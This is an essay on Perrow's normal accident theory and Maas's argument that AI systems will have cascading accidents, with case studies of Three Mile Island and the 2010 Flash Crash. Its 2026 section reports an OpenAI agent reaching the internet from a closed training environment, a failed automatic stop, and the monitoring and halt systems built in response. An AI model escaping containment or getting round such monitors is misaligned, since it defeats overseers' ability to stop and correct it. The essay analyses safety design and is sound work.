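# Normal accident theory applied to AI: Perrow, tight coupling and Maas's argument

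## What did Perrow mean by a normal accident?

Normal accident theory is an explanation from organisational sociology of why some technologies have serious accidents even when competent people design them well and run them carefully. The American sociologist Charles Perrow set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984, enlarged edition 1999). He argued that in some systems, several small failures will eventually interact in a way that neither designers nor operators foresaw, and the effects will spread before anyone can work out what is happening. He called such an event a normal accident, or system accident. Researchers have since applied the theory well beyond industrial plants, including to hospitals, and in 2018 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas applied it to artificial intelligence.

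Perrow called these accidents "normal" because the possibility is inherent in the system, not because they happen often. As he put it, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He wavered a little on how often they happen. In an earlier article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he called them infrequent but far from rare, while in the book he called them uncommon, even rare.

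### Three Mile Island

The theory grew out of one accident, at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. One loop of high-pressure water carries heat from the reactor's core to the steam generators, where a second loop absorbs the heat and drives the turbine. Water has to cover the core at all times because the fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reconstructed what happened almost to the second.

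Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a crew was clearing a blockage in a unit that purifies the water of the second loop. Water got past a leaking seal (the Commission blamed a faulty valve) into the air lines that operate the unit's valves. This was probably why the main pumps stopped, which cut off the reactor's cooling. Water had got into the air lines at least twice before, and nobody had fixed the problem.

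The turbine shut down within two seconds, as designed, and emergency pumps started. Fourteen seconds in, an operator saw that the pumps were running. They were delivering nothing because a valve was closed on each of the two emergency lines, probably since a test two days earlier. A maintenance tag hid one of the two lights showing that the valves were closed, and no one knows why the crew missed the other. They found the closed valves after eight minutes. The Commission concluded that the delay made no significant difference to the outcome, except by adding to the confusion.

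The relief valve mattered far more. As heat built up, pressure rose in the reactor's own loop and the valve opened to let off steam. The control rods dropped and the chain reaction stopped. The valve should have closed again at thirteen seconds, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of cooling water escaped, over a third of the total. The valve's light on the control panel showed only the electrical signal to the valve, not its position, so the operators thought the valve had shut. The light worked as designed, although Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls it broken. The design flaw was worse than a broken light because maintenance could not have fixed it.

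The instruments then gave conflicting readings. Water in the core was turning to steam and pushing the remaining water into the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the loop's pressure steady, so the level in the tank rose while the reactor was losing water. Two minutes in, emergency injection pumps began adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had learned in training never to let the tank fill up, so they stopped one pump and cut the other to less than a tenth of that rate. Over a hundred alarms went off within minutes. The drain pipe behind the relief valve was very hot, which should have been a clue, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and the crew had grown used to high readings. Someone finally closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m., but over half the core melted.

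The President's Commission found that equipment failures started the accident and that badly trained staff then made it much worse. Perrow thought most of these errors became errors only in hindsight. His 1981 article describes a similar incident in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the same kind of valve stuck and operators also cut the injection. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, were still debating whether to warn other plants when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

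That history also weakens Perrow's argument. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had described nearly the whole sequence in a report that reached the nuclear regulator sixteen months before the accident. Perrow answers that the regulator received some 2,000 event reports a year, and that no one could tell which one mattered until afterwards. His answer is fair to the people in the control room, but it is weaker support for the claim that such accidents are unforeseeable in principle.

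### Complexity and coupling

In 1981 Perrow still used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as near synonyms. His book separates the two concepts, which turns his account of one reactor into a theory.

Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system affect one another in unplanned sequences that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It arises where unrelated parts sit close together or share a connection, where processes feed back on themselves, and where people must infer the state of the system from indirect signs, as at Three Mile Island, which had no gauge for the water level in the core. The technology need not be advanced. Another of Perrow's examples is an oil tanker, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, that grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. Oil seeped along a path nobody had designed, from the gashed tank into the pump room next to it and then past a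 shaft into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded.

Tight coupling is a lack of slack between parts, so that what happens in one quickly affects the next and leaves little time to intervene. Steps cannot be delayed, their order is fixed, and there is only one way to get the result. Any buffer has to be designed in, because nobody will have time to improvise one. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty in other manufacturers' designs.

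Perrow treated both properties as matters of degree and set them against each other on a chart, with one example here from each quarter:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

A university is full of unexpected interactions, but a department can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision next term. A dam doesn't allow such corrections, though engineers can usually follow what happened when one fails. System accidents belong to the top right of Perrow's chart, where interactions are complex and coupling is tight. Perrow placed the systems by his own judgement, which is a weakness. Perrow (2001) reports in his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* that Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker later found a way to measure both properties in chemical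 plants and that their results supported him.

Component failure accidents are far more common than system accidents. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow in an expected sequence, as when a crane's cable snaps and the load falls on a boiler. Neither the death toll nor the number of broken parts distinguishes the two kinds. The Vaiont dam disaster in Italy killed 3,000 people, but Perrow still counted dams among the systems whose accidents are usually component failures.

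### Why more safeguards may not help

Perrow argued that the backups, alarms and automatic shut-offs added to guard against small failures are also parts, which can fail and interact with other parts. His strongest example is the misleading light. Engineers had installed it after the relief valve failed once before, so a safeguard added in response to one failure helped to cause the next. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a similar case at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, where a piece of zirconium fitted as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. *Normal Accidents* also describes how NORAD, the North American air defence command, sent its command posts a constant test message to confirm that the line was open. The message had the format of a real attack warning, with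 the number of missiles set to zero. A faulty 46-cent chip changed the zero to a two, and bomber crews started their engines.

A device and its backup that each fail once in a thousand times will fail together once in a million if their failures are independent. They will fail together more often if one event or shared flaw can disable both, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Perrow cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who traced common-mode failures to the complexity that designers add, often to prevent them.

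This is the place to be careful about the word "inevitable". Suppose that every operation of a system carries the same small probability of an accident, p, and that operations are independent. The chance of at least one accident in n operations is then

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the probability of an accident in each operation, p, is one in a million. The chance of at least one accident is then about 63% over a million operations and about 95% over three million. But this arithmetic holds for any imperfect system, including a simple and loosely coupled one. If Perrow had meant only this, his theory would be trivial, and an engineer could respond by lowering p. If p were one in a hundred million, the chance over a million operations would drop to about 1%.

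Perrow's distinctive claim is that added safeguards cannot make p, the probability of an accident, low enough in complex, tightly coupled systems, because the safeguards create new interactions. No one can calculate p reliably, either, when the dangerous paths are the ones analysts failed to list. Before Three Mile Island, an official study had judged core melts nearly impossible. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist John Downer (2010) explains the reasoning by noting that when millions of parts allow billions of possible interactions, some billion-to-one coincidence is almost bound to occur.

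Whether a safeguard adds more risk than it removes is an empirical question that none of this settles, and the answer may well differ between technologies. Perrow put aircraft in the dangerous quarter of his chart, yet he conceded in 2001 that commercial flying had become about as safe as a risky activity can be.

Reorganising the people is also difficult, because a complex, tightly coupled system needs both central control and local judgement. Perrow and his colleagues "could not find a way to have both." Events move fast in a tightly coupled system, and only those at the top can see all of it, so they need to be in control. But when small faults combine in odd ways, only the operators on the spot can make sense of them. Following the manual will sometimes lead a crew to disaster, as happened with the injection pumps, while a crew free to improvise may be too slow or may upset something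 elsewhere.

Perrow drew three policy options from his theory. Society can keep and improve a system whose accidents it can tolerate, as with civil aviation. It can redesign a system or scale it back so that interactions become more linear and coupling looser, even if this makes the system less efficient. Where the possible catastrophe is too large and redesign would not be enough, it should abandon the technology. The choice depends as much on how many people an accident could kill as on how likely the accident is.

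### What Perrow refused to call a normal accident

MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), a review of the book's new edition, said that Bhopal, Chernobyl, *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill had borne out Perrow's warnings perfectly. Perrow disagreed, writing in a 2001 article that none of the four was truly a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had all made large mistakes and each disaster was clearly avoidable. In the purest system accident, no one does anything seriously wrong.

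In his 1999 afterword, Perrow disagreed with the sociologist Diane Vaughan about the decision to launch *Challenger*, the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in 1986. Vaughan had explained the decision by a culture in which engineers and managers slowly came to accept warning signs as routine. Perrow saw managers overruling engineers who had objected, and wrote, "We miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power."

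He made the same argument about the 2008 financial crisis, though he had earlier suggested that global financial markets might belong among the dangerous systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown* (2010) argues that finance was such a system and that the crash resembled a system accident. Perrow's own chapter in the same volume, *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010), agrees that finance was complex and tightly coupled but denies that the crash was a system accident. He argues that key people in finance knew what risks they were imposing on their firms, their clients and the public, and that the system's structure made deception easier and the damage wider but did not cause the crisis.

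A system's place on Perrow's chart does not determine what kind of accident it has had. The test for a normal accident is demanding, and even Three Mile Island is an awkward fit. The operating company had left a known leak uncorrected and had taken three auxiliary pumps out of service in breach of federal rules. Perrow admitted that the company had not tried very hard to prevent accidents. But he argued that trying harder would not have been enough, which is a counterfactual claim.

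### The rival theory: high-reliability organisations

In the 1980s a group of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, asked the opposite question, how some organisations run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids. Roberts proposed a rough test, under which an organisation is a high-reliability organisation if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not.

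Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed the findings into five practices. Staff stay preoccupied with failure and treat near misses as warnings. They are reluctant to simplify, so they distrust the first simple explanation. They watch front-line operations closely. They commit to resilience by training to contain and recover from errors as well as to prevent them. In a crisis they defer to expertise, letting the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank. This last practice is a direct answer to Perrow's dilemma of authority, because it lets a carrier's crew keep a strict hierarchy in routine work and hand decisions downwards when something goes wrong.

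Perrow and the Berkeley researchers disagree about whether good organisation can make up for a dangerous structure. They also disagree about redundancy, which the Berkeley researchers consider a source of safety and Perrow a source of accidents. A clean safety record doesn't settle the dispute, because Perrow also expects catastrophes to be rare. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential, but each time other conditions for a disaster were missing. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system and, according to Perrow, found the high-reliability theory inadequate.

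Dulac and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic, but they also make the most damaging point against his rivals, which is that most of the organisations in the Berkeley studies were not both complex and tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time for correcting mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. La Porte and his co-author Paula Consolini wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing." Such knowledge is close to the opposite of interactive complexity, so it is unclear how much the five practices could help with a technology whose operators lack it.

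## Why does Maas expect AI systems to have normal accidents?

Matthijs Maas, then a researcher at the University of Copenhagen's law faculty, applied the theory to AI at a conference in New Orleans in February 2018. *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* (Maas, 2018) argued that many AI systems are complex, opaque, fast and tightly coupled, so regulators should plan for accidents that nobody can foresee. Maas wrote before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use, so his examples are trading algorithms, image classifiers and military systems. Later researchers have cited the paper, including in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a Google DeepMind report.

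Maas divides the problems of governing AI into "(ab)use" and "accident". (Ab)use covers harms from the intended uses of AI, such as surveillance, automated propaganda and the replacement of workers, while accidents are failures that nobody wanted. He worries that regulators will think of an accident as a factory robot hitting someone or a chatbot malfunctioning, and so underestimate how far a failure can spread through a network of AI systems.

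Most of Maas's argument had already appeared in work on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own. One precursor is *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). It has no named author, but Maas credits it to UNIDIR's John Borrie. The other is Paul Scharre's report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, written at an American think tank. The UNIDIR report drew on Scott Sagan's comparison of normal accident theory with the rival high-reliability theory to make two points Maas later used, that safety competes with other aims and that backups can cause accidents. Scharre added an account of what changes when a system has an enemy.

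Maas extended these arguments about weapons to AI in general. Weapons are an unusual starting point because they are dangerous by design and operate against people who want them to fail. The same arguments may not apply to a hospital's scheduling software.

### Complexity and opacity

Maas first claimed that operators cannot follow what happens inside many AI systems. He cited an estimate that the software industry makes 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code. Machine learning makes this harder because a neural network's behaviour depends on learned numbers, which engineers cannot read as they would read a program. Its outputs can also vary by chance, and no simulation covers every situation it may meet. Maas also wrote that formally proving such a system's behaviour is impossible, whereas UNIDIR had written only that it was not possible "currently". He thought research on interpreting these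 systems was still at an early stage.

The error rate is the weaker part of this evidence because it applies to all software, including many programs that never have a serious accident, and it doesn't measure how errors interact. The points about neural networks are more relevant, although opacity inside one model isn't obviously the same as unplanned interaction between parts.

Maas also misuses the theory's term "common-mode failure". He writes that AI systems suffer from such failures because it can be unclear whether an error came from a faulty sensor, biased training data, an attack or something else, but that is a problem of diagnosis. AI is prone to true common-mode failures because people run many copies of the same system. Scharre argues that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way, but thousands of identical weapons could. Maas's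 later call for more varied AI systems depends on this argument.

Maas's more original point is that opacity may prevent operators from learning from near misses, because nobody knows what one would look like. A system might then give few warnings before a serious failure, and its good record would be a poor guide to its safety. UNIDIR gives a possibly apocryphal example in which engineers train a system to recognise tanks in photographs, but it learns to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the weather happened to differ between the pictures with tanks and those without. Every correct answer is a near miss, since the system is right only because of the weather, but the engineers would have no reason to suspect a problem.

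If Maas is right that near misses with AI are hard to recognise, AI operators lose one of the main tools of high-reliability organisations, which treat near misses as warnings. Before Three Mile Island, engineers had recognised the near miss at Davis-Besse. But some close calls with AI are easy to recognise too. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company made six of them public in September. Maas's claim is therefore too strong as a general one. It may still be true that the most dangerous near misses go unnoticed, but no list of noticed incidents can confirm or refute that.

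### Coupling and speed

Maas argues that many AI applications make and carry out decisions so fast that their coupling is arguably tighter than a nuclear reactor's. He is referring to AI that is connected to large networks of devices, or that competes in financial markets, cyberspace or battle.

Maas was right to look for coupling in the way people deploy AI. UNIDIR had called machine learning systems tightly coupled partly because many of them consist of a single opaque network, but opacity has nothing to do with slack. A system can also be fast without being tightly coupled. A spam filter decides in an instant, but a message it wrongly blocks stays in a folder until someone retrieves it.

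Scharre argues that the damage a failing system can do depends on how hazardous its task is and on how much time passes before a person corrects it. With a human "in the loop", the system stops after each task and waits for approval. With a human "on the loop", it keeps going while someone watches and can intervene. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene in time. Maas worries that the person on the loop has only nominal control once the system acts faster than anyone can follow.

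Maas applies Perrow's warning about safeguards to software that monitors a system's own performance, automatic fail-safes and tripwires that react to forbidden behaviour. Such devices can also change how people behave. Operators may trust an automated system's output without checking it, a tendency called automation bias, and Maas adds that people who feel protected may take greater risks. His main example is the crews of American Patriot missile batteries, who approved a wrong identification in Iraq in 2003.

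UNIDIR explains why adding a machine to a human team, or a human to a machine, so often disappoints. Automation changes a person's work, though designers tend to assume it only takes over part of it. A pilot with an autopilot flies less but has to keep track of what the autopilot is doing, often with little feedback. Aircraft have crashed while the autopilot was working correctly because the crew misunderstood it, and clinical decision software has produced similar errors. This is the best-documented part of the case because it rests on real accidents in several fields. However, it supports a conclusion about human supervisors, and most of the systems involved did not use machine learning.

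### Other aims, and rivals

Maas thinks that the people who build and run AI systems will add to the risk created by the systems' structure, because safety is only one of their goals. An engineer near a release deadline has a reason not to report a small anomaly. A company may not tell its rivals about a security incident for fear of revealing how its system works. Operators also give up some safety for performance. For example, an AI that probes a network for weaknesses is useful because it tries unexpected things quickly, which also makes it hard to supervise.

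UNIDIR describes sharper versions of this conflict in the armed forces. A commander who wants to surprise the enemy may order radio silence, even though it stops the operator from monitoring an autonomous weapon or shutting it down. Commanders also don't want their own weapons to be too predictable, because the enemy could exploit that. These incentives are believable, but Maas gives no documented case of an AI company suppressing a report or sacrificing safety for other goals, so this step of the argument rests on analogy.

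Competition makes the conflict worse. Scharre observes that everyone who runs a nuclear plant wants it to work safely, while in war the other side is trying to make the system fail. Decisions rest on incomplete information, and there is less time to make them. Opponents can break into a system, feed it false data or exploit its predictable behavior. Maas adds adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, sometimes invisibly to the human eye, so that a neural network misreads them. An attacker can make them without access to the network's training data or internal logic. At the extreme, Maas fears that opposing systems could trigger each other and cause a "flash war".

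Scharre's best example is from September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a first strike of only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. Rivalry with the United States made such an error harder for Soviet leaders to discover. They had a hotline to Washington, but they could have learned little from it, because the Americans would have denied a real attack too. Soviet leaders would also have had only minutes to decide.

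Maas's last point about competition is that a race to deploy AI first may push even well-meaning developers to release systems they have barely tested. But the accidents that competition makes more likely are less like normal accidents, which somewhat weakens his argument. When an attacker fools a sensor, or a company rushes an untested model into use, somebody's choice explains much of the harm. Perrow refused to count the *Challenger* disaster as a system accident for that kind of reason, yet Maas lists it among the failures that the theory has helped to explain. Spoofing and hacking also blur Maas's own line between (ab)use and accident.

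### Two exceptions

Maas states his conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. He tells regulators to treat normal accidents as "an inevitability", and his abstract describes large, cascading errors the same way. Later in the paper he writes that many AI systems are likely to show "at least some propensity" to normal accidents, and that many are plausibly more susceptible than nuclear power or aviation. The weaker wording is more accurate, because he then names two kinds of deployment where the risk may be lower.

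The output of some AI systems passes through a slow human institution before it takes effect. Maas's example is criminal sentencing. An algorithm trained on biased data can mislead a court, which he considers a pressing problem. But courts act slowly, and some of their decisions can wait, so staff have a chance to spot an error or test the results for statistical discrepancies. Keeping a human in the loop there doesn't reduce performance and can be a fairly effective fail-safe. Maas adds "for now", since the protection lasts only as long as the institution stays slow.

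It also lasts only as long as people use the time they have. Automation bias can occur without time pressure, so a judge with a week to consider a risk score may still accept it without question. A biased score can also harm thousands of defendants one by one, without a cascade of failures. Normal accident theory would not cover that harm, but regulators would still need to address it.

The other exception is sectors where everyone involved wants the technology to be safe, such as healthcare, transport or critical infrastructure. Maas hopes this shared interest will lead rivals to exchange lessons. This fits badly with Perrow's theory, which puts nuclear plants in the most dangerous quarter of his chart even though all their operators want to avoid a meltdown. A common interest in safety removes some bad incentives, but it doesn't make a system less complex or less tightly coupled. Civil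 aviation is the best evidence for Maas's view, because it became very safe despite its place on the chart. Even so, the shared interest is better seen as lowering the risk than as exempting these sectors from the theory.

With these qualifications, Maas's argument applies to particular deployments. The same model could be low-risk when it drafts a memo that an official will read next week and high-risk when it controls a bank's trades. A regulator would need to know how quickly the outputs take effect, whether anyone can reverse them and who gains from speed. This narrower claim is easier to test because it implies that cascading accidents should cluster in fast, contested settings. Maas called for research on which sectors and applications are most at risk.

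### The remedies

Maas admits that his proposals are largely speculative. He first warns against relying on a human in the loop. Without other changes, he argues, that person may simply take the blame when something goes wrong. He calls this role a "moral crumple zone", a phrase he borrows from the researcher Madeleine Elish, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. This is consistent with his remarks about sentencing, given the condition that a human check needs time.

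Maas would rather change the system around the person. He argues that developers and regulators should look for ways to loosen coupling or reduce opacity, and should limit an AI's speed or autonomy when it works outside the environment it was built for. Organisations should share incident reports. Regulators should encourage a variety of AI architectures, so that one flaw cannot make every system fail at once, and should support research into explainable AI. Maas thinks such changes are possible because AI is easier to reconfigure than a nuclear power station.

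Maas cites the precautionary principle as legal support, which allows governments to act against a serious risk before the evidence is complete. UNIDIR had considered a much stronger use of it, a ban or moratorium on autonomous weapons that would put the burden on their advocates to prove them safe. Maas uses it to justify redesign and research. Perrow proposed abandoning the most dangerous technologies, but Maas does not say which uses of AI, if any, society should abandon. This is a considerable gap, because he argues that some accidents are inevitable.

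Two of his proposals also conflict with his own premises. Take the call for variety. Suppose that ten firms all use the same AI model, and that there is a 1% chance in a given year that some event triggers a flaw in it. Then there is a 1% chance that all ten fail together. If they use ten different models, each with its own independent 1% chance of failure, a joint failure of all ten becomes practically impossible. But the chance that at least one fails rises to

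1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, one-tenth of a firm per year. Variety replaces a rare failure of all the firms at once with more frequent failures of single firms. This helps if failures stay contained, as they would among ten hospitals that have little to do with one another, but it makes things worse if one failure sets off the rest, as happens in a tightly coupled system. Variety therefore works best after the coupling has been loosened. Ten different models that interact also form 45 different pairs, and each pair may behave in its own unexpected way. In practice, the failures would not be fully independent either, since developers use similar methods and data.

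The other conflict arises at the end, where Maas asks whether future AI might reliably monitor other AI and pick out "signatures of failure". He has already argued that monitoring software adds parts that can fail, and that nobody may know what a near-accident looks like. A monitor that resembles the system it watches could also share its blind spots. Maas raises AI monitoring only as a research question, so he does not quite contradict himself, but he gives no reason to think his objections would not apply to an AI monitor.

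### Similar measures in 2026

Several current rules and practices resemble the remedies on Maas's list and show what they look like in practice. They aren't evidence of his influence, because aviation and heavy industry have long used incident reports and emergency stops.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, according to the trade news site The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Maas wanted organisations to learn from one another, and a report to a state government helps them do so only if officials pass the lessons on. The American nuclear regulator had the crucial report before Three Mile Island but missed its importance. A duty to report critical incidents may also not cover the small anomalies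 that Maas feared companies would ignore.

A further difficulty is that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote with SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act in mind, applies its risk assessments to models it has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. But serious incidents can happen well before release. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) described one from September in which an agent reached the internet from a closed training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that an automatic stop had failed.

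OpenAI has since tried to shorten that delay. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training to release, including training without live internet access. A companion page, *Control Room*, describes a central system that connects every research job in which a model produces output. The system can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In Scharre's terms, this cuts the time between failure and correction, and so reduces the damage a failing model can do.

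The 35 seconds begin only once a person or program has decided to act. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a rule under which OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If they used the full half hour, the halt would take up about 2% of the time between alert and stop. Most of the remaining risk would lie in noticing and understanding the problem, which is where Perrow would expect it. To do this, OpenAI relies partly on automated monitors that follow a model's reasoning and its use of tools, so it is already trying a safeguard that Maas only wondered about. The September failure shows that such safeguards can break, but not that they add more risk than they remove.

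A system connected to everything can itself cause a common-mode failure. OpenAI built Control Room to stop all model output if Control Room goes down, so a fault in it should interrupt research without letting any output through. The crew at Three Mile Island could not make the reactor safe by shutting it down. A halted model produces nothing more, although messages it has already sent or code it has already run elsewhere may continue to have effects. The comparison favours AI as long as stopping is safe, but much less so once a model runs a service that people depend on from minute to minute.

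OpenAI has also moved towards the precautionary idea that developers should have to show that their work is safe. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that no frontier training run with reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding it for results, should continue without structured safety documents. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in other hazardous industries. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a distant goal and doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings "emergent complexity". Maas had given much the same reason for expecting accidents.

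## What does the 2010 Flash Crash show about interacting AI systems?

If Maas is right, cascading accidents should cluster where automated systems act fast and compete with one another, as they do in financial markets. The best-known accident of this kind happened in American markets on 6 May 2010. CNNMoney reported that the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, and then regained much of the loss. Traders call such a rapid fall and recovery, produced largely by automated trading, a flash crash.

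The crash is good evidence that automated systems can fail together while each does roughly what its owner wanted. It is weaker evidence about AI, because most of the programs involved followed fairly simple rules that people had written.

### How the crash happened

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, investigated the crash together. Their joint findings of September 2010, in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, start with a single large sale. Traders were already nervous about the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. an asset manager, widely reported to be Waddell & Reed of Kansas, began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, so selling them protects an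 investor against a fall in shares.

The firm left the sale to an algorithm told to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the firm had combined manual trading with algorithms that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

The algorithm's rule was simple:

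sales this minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the previous minute

If the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If trading doubles to 20,000 contracts, it sells 1,800, even if prices are falling. The rule makes sense when high volume means many buyers, but on 6 May much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. These firms hold few contracts at a time, so after buying from the algorithm they soon wanted to sell, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

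This becomes a feedback loop if the contracts are resold quickly enough. Suppose each contract the algorithm sells changes hands k times within a minute. Selling 900 contracts then creates 900k trades, and the algorithm sells 9% of that volume, or 81k contracts, in the next minute. That is more than 900 once k exceeds about eleven. If k is fifteen, sales rise from 900 to 1,215 and then to about 1,640, without any new buyer entering the market. Real traders did not pass contracts on at a constant rate, but the example shows how an algorithm can respond to trading caused by its own sales as if it were new demand.

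The fall then spread to shares. Some firms profit from small differences between the price of a future and the prices of the shares behind it, so they bought the cheap futures and sold shares. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) wrote that these links between markets made the problem worse.

Meanwhile, computers at the New York Stock Exchange had slowed down. The data feed that the exchange sold directly to trading firms was late by about 0.008 seconds on average, but its public data for several shares was more than 20 seconds late. Many firms compared the two feeds to check for errors, and their programs stopped trading when the feeds did not match. Other programs stopped because prices had moved too far. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny.

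At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago exchange that runs the E-Mini market halted trading for five seconds under a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically stops trading when prices move too far too fast. According to IFM (2011), a training body for the financial industry, traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the halt, but no order could go through. Prices then began to recover, and by about 3 p.m. most shares were back near their earlier levels. The selling algorithm kept running until about 2:51, while prices were rising, so its sales alone cannot explain the fall.

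### Was it a normal accident?

Min and Borch (2022), two sociologists at Copenhagen Business School, make the most detailed case for calling the crash a normal accident in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*. They drew on 189 interviews with people at 141 institutions and on fieldwork at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people that trades using machine learning. They argue that automated markets have both of Perrow's dangerous properties. Interactions are complex because more than 15,000 traders with different strategies were trading the E-Mini during the crash, while shares traded on 13 national exchanges and over 40 other venues. Coupling is tight because the fastest algorithms respond to new orders within millionths of a second, too quickly for anyone to step in.

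They argue that precautions that make sense for one firm can harm the whole market. A firm that stops trading when its data looks wrong is being careful, and a high-reliability organisation would probably do the same. But if many firms stop at once, the market loses its buyers and prices fall further. Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a set level, can do similar harm. One firm's sale lowers the price and triggers another firm's order, and nobody can predict the chain of sales because these orders stay hidden until they are triggered.

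The Flash Crash adds to Perrow's warning about safeguards by showing that they can protect their owners while harming others in the market. At Three Mile Island, the misleading light confused the operators it was meant to help. In the Flash Crash, a firm that reviewed only its own performance might conclude that its controls had worked perfectly.

The best example of the paradox is disputed, however. Min and Borch follow the economist Eric Aldrich and his co-authors, who consider data delays critical, but the regulators did not think that pauses caused by the delays played a dominant role. The argument doesn't depend entirely on who is right, since the regulators also found that falling prices had led firms to cut back or stop trading.

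An incident at Tyler Capital shows how hard it is to solve the problem inside one firm. The firm's network provider had laid two transatlantic cables far apart so that one would survive if the other broke. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both, an example of a common-mode failure. Tyler's program could still trade from a server near Chicago, but staff in London could no longer monitor it closely. They followed their emergency procedure, decided that a slower backup tool was not good enough and switched the program off, which took almost 30 minutes. Min and Borch regard this as good high-reliability practice, but note that 30 minutes is a very long time in such a market.

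On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a 30-minute response would have cost it roughly $300 million, though a firm that could see it was losing money would probably act faster than Tyler did. The SEC found that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of Knight's eight servers, where dormant old code then sent out millions of unintended orders. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly.

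Despite that confusion, Knight's loss looks more like a component failure accident than a normal accident. One part failed, and the bad orders followed fairly directly. They distorted some prices but did not bring down the market. Tight coupling can make an accident much more expensive without making it a normal accident. At Knight, speed turned an ordinary mistake into a ruinous one, and a competitor soon bought the firm.

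### Rival explanations

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, disagreed that the large sale was to blame. It called the sale genuine hedging and pointed out that it made up 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-Mini contracts traded that day, and less than 9% of the volume while the sale lasted. The share of the whole day's trading is a poor measure of the sale's effect during a few minutes when buyers were scarce. The algorithm was set to target 9% of volume, so its share while it was selling would have been much the same however fragile the market was.

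Another dispute is whether high-frequency traders caused the crash. In a June 2010 survey, over 80% of American retail financial advisers said that overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading was a main cause of the volatility on 6 May. *The Flash Crash*, a study by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, used detailed trading records to test this and concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash. They traded that day as they had on the three days before. This supports the normal accident interpretation, because behaviour that had been harmless became part of a cascade when the conditions around it changed.

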